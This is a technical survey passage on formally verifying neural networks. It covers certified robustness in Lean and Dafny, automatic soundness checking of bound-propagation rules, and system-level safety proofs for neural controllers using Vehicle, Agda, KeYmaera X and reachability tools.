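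Checking can be very fast for a small model. On a classifier of 8 × 8 digit images, Lean took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image and certified 318 of 360 test images as robust. But this classifier is linear, with no hidden layer, so these results are weak evidence about larger networks.

### What "Lean-verified" means for the MNIST results

George and colleagues also tried 30 queries about fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST data set.

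| Program | Bounds | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLean | intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| TorchLean | linear | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| TorchLean | linear, with imported slopes α | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN on a processor | linear, optimised | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN on a GPU | linear, optimised | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

Importing optimised slopes made Lean faster but did not let it prove any more queries. George and colleagues suggest that proving more would require better bounds for the hidden neurons, or splitting the problem into cases. The seven additional results depend on the correctness of an unverified program until Lean has checked certificates for them.

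George and colleagues describe the results computed in Lean as "Lean-verified", but these runs did not produce proofs of the six properties that Lean's kernel had checked. They used Lean's built-in 64-bit Float, and the kernel has no definition of how that type adds or multiplies, so it can't derive a theorem from the numbers the program computed.

For these six properties, "Lean-verified" means that a program written in Lean, using rules that are sound for exact numbers, ran with ordinary floating-point numbers and answered "safe". The user still has to trust three other things:

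- Rounding did not change the answer, as it did in the attack on MIPVerify. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to the nearest number, so a computed upper bound can be slightly too low.
- Lean's compiler and its floating-point code work correctly.
- The Python script that converted the network and the property made no mistake.

TorchLean does offer a stronger option, which uses ranges whose endpoints are IEEE32Exec numbers and rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. George and colleagues have proved that each supported operation on such ranges encloses the true result. But IEEE32Exec is slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one step took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long.

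That step was part of a search for states in which the controller violates a stability condition. Anyone can check the states it finds, so a user could run the search in Python instead. The two runs also ended differently, with nine candidate violations out of ten in Python and seven in TorchLean. The slowdown is still a concern for the bounds, which do have to be reliable. If computing them slowed down as much, a calculation that takes a tenth of a second in Python would take more than two hours.

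### A robustness certifier in Dafny

In Dafny, a programmer attaches conditions to each function, and an SMT solver checks that the code satisfies them. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used Dafny to verify a complete program that certifies one property, local robustness within a Euclidean distance ε.

For each pair of classes i and j, the program computes a Lipschitz bound Lᵢⱼ, which means that the difference between their scores changes by at most Lᵢⱼ·d when the input moves by a distance d. If the winning class j at x leads every other class i by more than ε·Lᵢⱼ, moving the input by up to ε cannot change the result, so the program never has to examine the region around x.

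The program finds Lᵢⱼ by multiplying one factor per layer. A matrix M can stretch a vector by at most its operator norm ‖M‖, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. Lᵢⱼ is therefore at most the product of the norms of all hidden layers, times the length of the difference between rows i and j of the last matrix. The proof is again an induction over the layers.

For the two-input network, the same method bounds the rate of change of y by 2.30 · 2.24 ≈ 5.1, while the true maximum is 3, the length of the gradient (0, 3). In deep networks such gaps can multiply, so the method works best on networks trained to keep the bounds small. Tobler and colleagues used a training method by Leino and colleagues, who had also written an unverified certifier based on the same idea.

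#### Computing the norms safely

The older certifier estimates each norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, the estimate is too small and the program may certify an output that isn't robust. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. Gram iteration replaces the matrix M with MᵀM n times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes n further square roots. For the first layer of the two-input network, whose true norm is 2.303, this gives 2.646 for n = 0, 2.360 for n = 1 and 2.306 for n = 2.

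Dafny runs real-number arithmetic on exact fractions, which would soon have enormous numbers of digits. The program therefore truncates the entries to 16 decimal places at each step and adds a proven bound on the resulting error. Its square root method never returns a value below the true root.

While writing the verified program, Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the older one:

- To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector. For networks with small weights, this makes the Lipschitz bounds too small. Rescaling the weights of an ordinary MNIST network was enough to exploit this. The certifier reported 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust for ε = 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
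- If all scores are equal, it certifies the output for every ε. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output.
- Rounding can turn the bounds for a network with extremely small weights into 0, and the program then certifies everything.

#### Results and remaining assumptions

The table gives results for three networks trained with Leino and colleagues' method. The last column shows the time the program takes to compute the Lipschitz bounds once.

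| Data set | Hidden layers | ReLUs | Accuracy | ε | Certified | Correct and certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 min |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 12 | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 8 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 h |

Once it has the bounds, the program needs about 8 milliseconds per output, whatever the size of the network. On all three networks, the share of images it certified was at most 0.30 percentage points below the unverified program's. But the changes it covers are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.3 on an MNIST image allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 by about 0.011 each.

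On CIFAR-10, the limiting factor is the type of network. The program supports only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and the one in the table classifies 57.7 per cent of images correctly. Tobler and colleagues cite an unverified result for a more advanced architecture, in which 78.1 per cent of images are both classified correctly and certified at the same ε. Biases should be easy to add, since they cancel when we subtract the outputs for two inputs.

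The proof also rests on assumptions. Tobler and colleagues entered the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and two standard facts about matrix norms into Dafny as axioms, without proving them there. These facts are true, but Dafny would not detect a mistake in how they were written down. Dafny has no small kernel to check its proofs, so the user also has to trust its translation into formulas, the SMT solver and the compiler.

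The theorem also assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, so a deployed network may pass the certifier slightly different scores from those the theorem assumes. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this problem. Training can add to it. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with certified Lipschitz bounds, the recent method LipNeXt uses reduced precision to enforce its bound more efficiently, which makes the bound depend on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

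### Letting an SMT solver prove the rules

Designers of a new bound-propagation method usually prove its rules sound by hand. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small language for writing such rules so that a computer can check them. Methods that take thousands of lines in existing libraries can be written in tens of lines in this language. DeepPoly, which uses straight-line bounds much like CROWN's, takes 20 lines.

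Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, then gave the language a precise meaning and developed ProveSound, which proves the rules with an SMT solver. For the upper line of an undecided ReLU, we can write the question as a formula with three unknowns:

l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u and max(z, 0) > u(z − l)/(u − l)

If the solver returns UNSAT, the line is sound for every ReLU in every network. If a programmer forgot to subtract l in the numerator and wrote uz/(u − l), the solver could return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1 but the supposed upper bound is ½.

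Here the solver handles one operation at a time, whereas an ACAS Xu query involves 300 ReLUs together. The formula contains products of unknowns, which make the arithmetic harder, but the formula stays small no matter how large the network is.

Other rules are more complicated because a neuron's linear bound may refer to neurons anywhere earlier in the network. ProveSound handles them with a "symbolic DNN", a small piece of network with unknown values that represents every place where the rule could apply. The solver assumes the existing bounds in this piece are correct and looks for values that violate the new one. This check is the induction step in the proof for whole networks.

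Singh and colleagues report that ProveSound can verify methods for networks with any number of layers, each with millions of parameters. The guarantee has a size limit because the verification is "bounded", whereas a proof by induction in Lean covers layers of every size. The 2024 version of the check took a few minutes for state-of-the-art methods.

ProveSound checks the mathematical rule, so mistakes in the surrounding code can remain. For example, checking the averaging rule alone would probably have missed the average-pooling error in auto_LiRPA. Singh and colleagues considered verifying such libraries directly with Dafny, but judged them too large and too dependent on low-level programming.

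Automatic checking also lets a language model write the rules. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), a model proposes a rule in ConstraintFlow and ProveSound checks it. If the rule is unsound, the model receives a counterexample and a measure of how far the rule is from sound, then tries again. The user doesn't have to trust the model, because only rules that pass ProveSound's check are accepted.

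### What the proof costs

Proving a verifier correct does not in itself make its bounds looser. The Dafny program did almost as well as its unverified counterpart because both use the same kind of bound. TorchLean proved fewer than half as many MNIST queries as α-CROWN because its developers had not yet reproduced all of α-CROWN's optimisation. Even α-CROWN's bounds leave many queries unresolved without splits, as SuperSimple's results on ACAS Xu showed.

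The loss of speed comes mainly from the arithmetic. Calculating with exact fractions or simulated 32-bit numbers is much slower than using the processor's own arithmetic, and the most direct way to avoid them, Lean's built-in Float, puts the calculation outside what the kernel can check. The slowness is easy to accept in the Dafny program because it computes the Lipschitz bounds only once per network. A verifier that splits would have to compute new bounds for every branch, possibly thousands of times per query. As a compromise, a verifier could run interval arithmetic on the processor itself and round outwards, as Tobler and colleagues suggest for their program, but the user would then have to trust the processor's rounding.

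Human effort is harder to measure. Tobler and colleagues give no hours or lines of proof for their program, but cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. They chose a simple method partly because verification takes so much effort. In TorchLean, each new operation needs a definition, a shape rule and bound rules with proofs, plus a derivative rule if users want to train with it.

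If the whole verifier were proved correct, each new method for closing branches earlier would need its own proof, but a certificate checker needs a new proof only when a certificate contains a new kind of step. Developers can therefore change the search as often as they like if only the bound rules and the final check are inside the theorem prover.

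## How does a result about a network become part of a proof about a whole system?

Property 1 of ACAS Xu limits one output of one network. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move, how often the system issues an advisory and how the pilot responds, none of which are included in a query about the network. Proving that a whole system is safe requires modeling the physics and the ordinary code around the network, then reasoning about every moment of a journey that may have no fixed length.

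A theorem prover can reason about the whole system, usually by induction over time, and reduce the problem to one condition on the network. A dedicated verifier can then check that condition.

### A car in a crosswind

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and a sensor measures its distance from the centre line. At each time step, a neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings and changes the car's sideways velocity. The theorem is that the car never leaves the road if the wind never shifts by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

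Let p be the car's position, v its sideways velocity, w the wind and s the sensor reading. A prime marks the value one step later:

w′ = w + shift

p′ = p + v + w′

s′ = p′ + error

v′ = v + controller(s′, s)

The proof needs the following condition on the controller, for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25:

|controller(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

We can see where this condition comes from by calculating the position after one more step:

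p″ = 2p′ − p + controller(s′, s) + shift

If the controller returned exactly −2s′ + s, the positions would cancel. Only the sensor errors and the new wind shift would remain, and together they are at most 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, so the controller's output may differ from −2s′ + s by up to 1.25.

The rest of the proof is by induction. If the last two positions were within 3 metres of the centre, both readings were within 3.25 metres, so the condition applies and the next position is also within 3 metres. The car starts at the centre with no wind and no sideways velocity, so it is at most 1 metre away after the first step. Daggitt and colleagues carried out this proof in Agda for observation sequences of any length.

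### From metres to Marabou and back

The network doesn't take its inputs in metres. Like most networks, it works with scaled inputs, in this case x = (s + 4)/8, which turns the range from −4 to 4 into the range from 0 to 1. The full argument therefore has three parts:

- Any controller that meets the condition in metres keeps the car on the road.
- Any network that meets a matching condition on scaled inputs also meets the condition in metres.
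- The trained network meets the condition on scaled inputs.

Agda suits the statement about the road and Marabou suits the one about the trained network, but neither suits the statement that connects them. Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. Without a tool to address it, a person has to write the condition once for Agda and again for Marabou, then check by hand whether the two versions agree.

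Vehicle is a language and compiler that generates all versions from one specification. The user writes the condition in metres, together with the scaling function. The compiler negates the condition and rewrites it in terms of the network's inputs x₁ and x₂ and its output y. Substituting s′ = 8x₁ − 4 and s = 8x₂ − 4 gives two queries. Both require x₁ and x₂ to lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and each adds one description of a bad output:

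y + 16x₁ − 8x₂ ≥ 5.25

y + 16x₁ − 8x₂ ≤ 2.75

If Marabou returns UNSAT for both queries, the condition holds. If it finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts the values back to metres, so an engineer can read them as positions on the road.

Vehicle can't prove anything that Marabou can't. It rejects specifications that contain products of variables or mix "for all" with "there exists", and it shows the user which part caused the problem. This helps because some specifications are more than 300 lines long. Vehicle can also turn the specification into a training loss that penalises the network for violating it. That makes a successful proof more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

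After a successful check, Vehicle writes an Agda file containing the controller as a function with no definition, the condition in metres, and a macro that calls Vehicle to check whether Marabou has proved the condition. Agda users recheck their files several times a minute, so Vehicle stores Marabou's result with a hash, a short fingerprint, of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails.

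Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) had already completed the car proof with an earlier version of Vehicle, for a network without input scaling. That network had over 20,000 nodes, and Marabou took about 20 seconds to answer both queries on a laptop. They acknowledge that the network is larger than the task needs. They also report that earlier work in Rocq had represented networks of only 10 or 20 nodes inside the prover. Vehicle can handle a much larger network because it keeps the weights out of the prover.

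Daggitt and colleagues (2026) connect Vehicle to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well as Agda. In each of the four, they prove that a discrete system with a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time. In Rocq, they also prove this for a medical device whose state changes continuously.

### What the car proof takes on trust

Agda checks the induction, but several other things must be correct for the theorem to apply to the car:

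- **Marabou's answer.** Agda accepts UNSAT without a certificate, so an error in Marabou would go unnoticed.
- **Vehicle's translations.** Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translation into queries is sound. They have not proved this for the export to theorem provers.
- **The stored result.** The macro relies on Vehicle's record of what Marabou answered.
- **The arithmetic.** The specification uses exact numbers, while the deployed network rounds.
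- **The model.** The wind, the sensor and the car must behave as the equations assume.

In the 2022 version, a careless user could also change a number in the statement in the generated Agda file, for instance from 1.25 to 0.25, and Vehicle would not detect it. Daggitt and colleagues stored a hash of that file too, but an Agda macro couldn't determine which file it was running in, so it couldn't check the file against the hash.

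A wrong answer from Marabou wouldn't make Agda's logic inconsistent, because at least one function, −2s′ + s, meets the condition. The theorem would still hold for that function, but it wouldn't prove anything about the network in the car.

### Proving a set of safe actions first

The car in the Agda model moves in steps, and the proof doesn't cover its position between them. Engineers describe the continuous motion of physical systems with differential equations. Differential dynamic logic is for reasoning about programs that combine such equations with ordinary computation, and KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for it.

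Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, begin with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each state without choosing one. One of their examples is adaptive cruise control. Let p be the gap to the car in front, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative when the cars are getting closer) and a the acceleration the controller chooses, where a positive value helps to widen the gap. The controller makes a new choice at least every T seconds, and B is the strongest braking available. The system must always keep enough distance to stop:

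p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B)

Full braking is always allowed. Any other a is allowed if there will still be enough distance after T seconds,

p + Tv + ½T²a > (v + Ta)²/(2B),

and if the gap doesn't reach zero in the meantime. In KeYmaera X, the user proves that a car that follows these rules never hits the one in front, however long the trip.

For example, take T = 0.1 and B = 100, the values in the paper, with p = 10 and v = −40. The stopping distance is 8, so the car is still safe. If the controller did nothing for 0.1 seconds, the gap would shrink to 6 and the car could no longer stop in time. The inequality requires a to be at least about 47. A network may output any such value, perhaps the smallest for the passengers' comfort.

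A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. A solver then checks whether the network chooses a forbidden action in any state with enough stopping distance. If the answer is UNSAT, the network does only what the envelope allows, so the safety proof applies to it too. Teuber and colleagues prove this step as a general theorem, by induction over the control cycles. An engineer who retrains the network has to repeat only the solver query.

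The same formula can also serve as a monitor while the car is driving, triggering emergency braking whenever the network chooses a forbidden action. This requires no network verification, but the car then depends on the monitor, and a poor network could trigger the braking constantly.

### Queries with products and squares

The formula contains v² and the product of p and a, which tools like Marabou don't accept. Teuber and colleagues therefore built N³V, a program that bounds each nonlinear expression above and below by piecewise-linear ones and passes the resulting linear queries to the dedicated verifier nnenum.

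Some of the counterexamples nnenum finds exist only because the enclosure is too wide. N³V filters these out with the SMT solver Z3. In the region around a counterexample where every ReLU keeps its state, the network is a linear function. The only unknowns in the formula Z3 gets are therefore the network's inputs, and the cruise control network has two.

With this division of labour, N³V took 87 seconds on a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs. When Teuber and colleagues gave the entire problem to Z3, it returned "unknown" after 510 seconds, and dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT didn't finish within 12 hours.

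The formulas also combine many conditions with "and" and "or". One formula for aircraft allowed up to 39 trillion combinations of linear constraints. N³V grouped them by input region and needed about 19,000 queries.

### Cruise control, aircraft and a Zeppelin

The network with 256 ReLUs was unsafe: it output a forbidden action for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting more of the training runs in the regions N³V had identified. N³V then proved the new network safe in 124 seconds, except when the gap was at most 0.08 and changing slowly. An emergency brake would have to cover that region.

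The aircraft networks belong to a vertical version of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Each previous advisory has its own network, with 270 ReLUs in six layers. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that earlier researchers had proved safe in differential dynamic logic. The table shows their results for an intruder in level flight.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | First counterexample after | Unsafe regions |
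|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 0.04 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 0.08 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 0.97 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 0.36 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 1.39 h | 5,259 |
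| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 0.53 h | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb and then reverses the advice. Six seconds later, the aircraft come dangerously close, although a different advisory would have prevented this.

The two positive results don't prove the whole system safe, because a different network takes over as soon as the advisory changes. They also don't cover the advisory "clear of conflict". When the intruder was climbing or descending, a less thorough search found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

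The third example is a controller that steers a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. After training, it flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V then took 4.1 hours to show that the controller's actions were potentially unsafe in large parts of the input space. Crashes require particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the random tests.

Finding an envelope is the hard part of applying this method to a new kind of system. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) provides one for driving straight ahead on a highway, with a proof that holds for any choice of the model's parameters.

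### Computing where the system can go

Closed-loop reachability tools can prove a system safe for a limited time without an envelope or an induction. The user supplies the differential equations, the network and a set of starting states. The tool then encloses every output the network can give for those states, and every state the system can reach before the next control decision. It repeats these steps until the time limit. If the enclosure never touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for that length of time.

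*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks, several of which have more than one version. The time limits range from under a second to 40 seconds of simulated time. The table counts the versions for which each tool reported a result.

| Tool | Safe or goal reached | Violated | Unknown | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 412 s |
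| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 825 s |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 33 s |

No controller in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. These networks are far smaller than the image classifiers that α,β-CROWN can verify, even though CROWN-Reach uses the same bound-propagation library. The main difficulty is the loop, because any error in the enclosure becomes part of the input for the next control decision, and errors can grow until the result is useless. The CartPole benchmark, in which a moving cart balances a pole, has 500 control decisions in 10 seconds. CORA was the only tool to prove it, and only after shrinking every side of the starting region to 40 per cent of its original length.

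The spacecraft-docking benchmark is still unsolved. Its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, which makes the safety condition nonlinear.

These tools need much less proof work than KeYmaera X, but they aren't fully automatic. CORA's developers tuned its settings for every benchmark, and JuliaReach divided the starting states of one system into 240 boxes. How the network was trained can make more difference than tuning the tool. CORA needed 412 seconds for a robot controller with standard training and about 2 seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertainty about its state.

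All four tools proved the competition's cruise-control benchmark in about 3 seconds or less. The proof covers 5 seconds of driving, from initial speeds that vary by only 0.2. Teuber and colleagues tried four tools of this kind on their own cruise-control network, from a starting region containing 0.009 per cent of the states that N³V had covered. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to cover 0.1 seconds of driving. Teuber and colleagues chose the settings for the other tools themselves, so the tools' developers might have got better results.

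In principle, a proof for one control period can be enough for all time. If every state in a safe region leads back into that region, the system never leaves it. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV, but it couldn't represent the curved boundary v² = 2Bp exactly, so they had to leave out a strip of states near it, where the network is most likely to make a dangerous choice. With coarse settings, NNV then "verified" even the network they knew could crash.

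### Where the parts don't fit together

Splitting a proof between several tools can introduce errors that no single tool can detect, such as mismatched units. Sasaki and colleagues describe the aircraft advisories in feet per second, so "descend at least 1500 ft/s" would require the aircraft to fall faster than sound. Teuber and colleagues give the same advisories in feet per minute, which makes the required rate 25 feet per second. The competition's code may use the right unit, but a tool that followed the written description would check a different system.

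Scaling errors are less obvious. Suppose the software in Vehicle's car computed (s + 5)/10 instead of (s + 4)/8. A reading of 3.25 metres would become 0.825, which corresponds to 2.6 metres under the correct scaling. Even a network that computed −2s′ + s exactly would miss the ideal value by up to 1.95, more than the 1.25 the proof allows. Vehicle's hash wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it covers the network file and not the code that prepares the inputs. One remedy, used in the docking benchmark, is to build the scaling into the network as an extra linear layer, so that the verifier and the deployed software use the same scaling.

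Assumptions about timing can also change the answer. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller makes a new decision every 0.05 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that this controller meets its specification. Immrax found a violation, but it modeled the network as reacting continuously. Both answers can be correct, because Immrax analyzed a different system from the one the benchmark defines.

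Finally, exporting the network can change it. George and colleagues point out that some exporters record the operations performed in a single run, so they can miss branches the program would take for other inputs. A hash confirms that the exported file hasn't changed since verification, but not that it matches the original program.

### Is there a complete chain from certificate to system proof?

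Nobody appears to have published a whole-system proof in which the theorem prover checks a certificate for the network result. Daggitt and colleagues list certificates among their priorities for Vehicle because theorem provers currently have to accept, without checking, Vehicle's result that the network meets the condition. Many of the parts already exist. Marabou can produce certificates, Desmartin and colleagues have a verified checker in Imandra, and Vehicle now exports to Imandra.

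Vehicle's Agda export leaves the controller undefined, so a certificate about particular weights can't prove anything about it. To use the certificate, the prover would need a definition of the network and a proof that Marabou's equations and bounds describe that network and the condition in metres. TorchLean already defines networks inside Lean, but its controller example doesn't prove a whole system safe.

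Network size is another obstacle. Desmartin and colleagues tested their checker on networks with up to 137 ReLUs, while the car's network in 2022 had over 20,000 nodes. But the car doesn't need a network that large, because a linear function can steer it. A small controller for the same road would be a realistic first test of the complete chain.

A complete certificate for the KeYmaera X route would have to cover nnenum's answers, Z3's answers, and the way N³V split the original formula. For the "do not climb" network alone, N³V generated about 1,700 queries for nnenum, and the proof succeeded only because Z3 ruled out the false counterexamples. nnenum's wrong answers in the 2026 competition show why certificates are needed.
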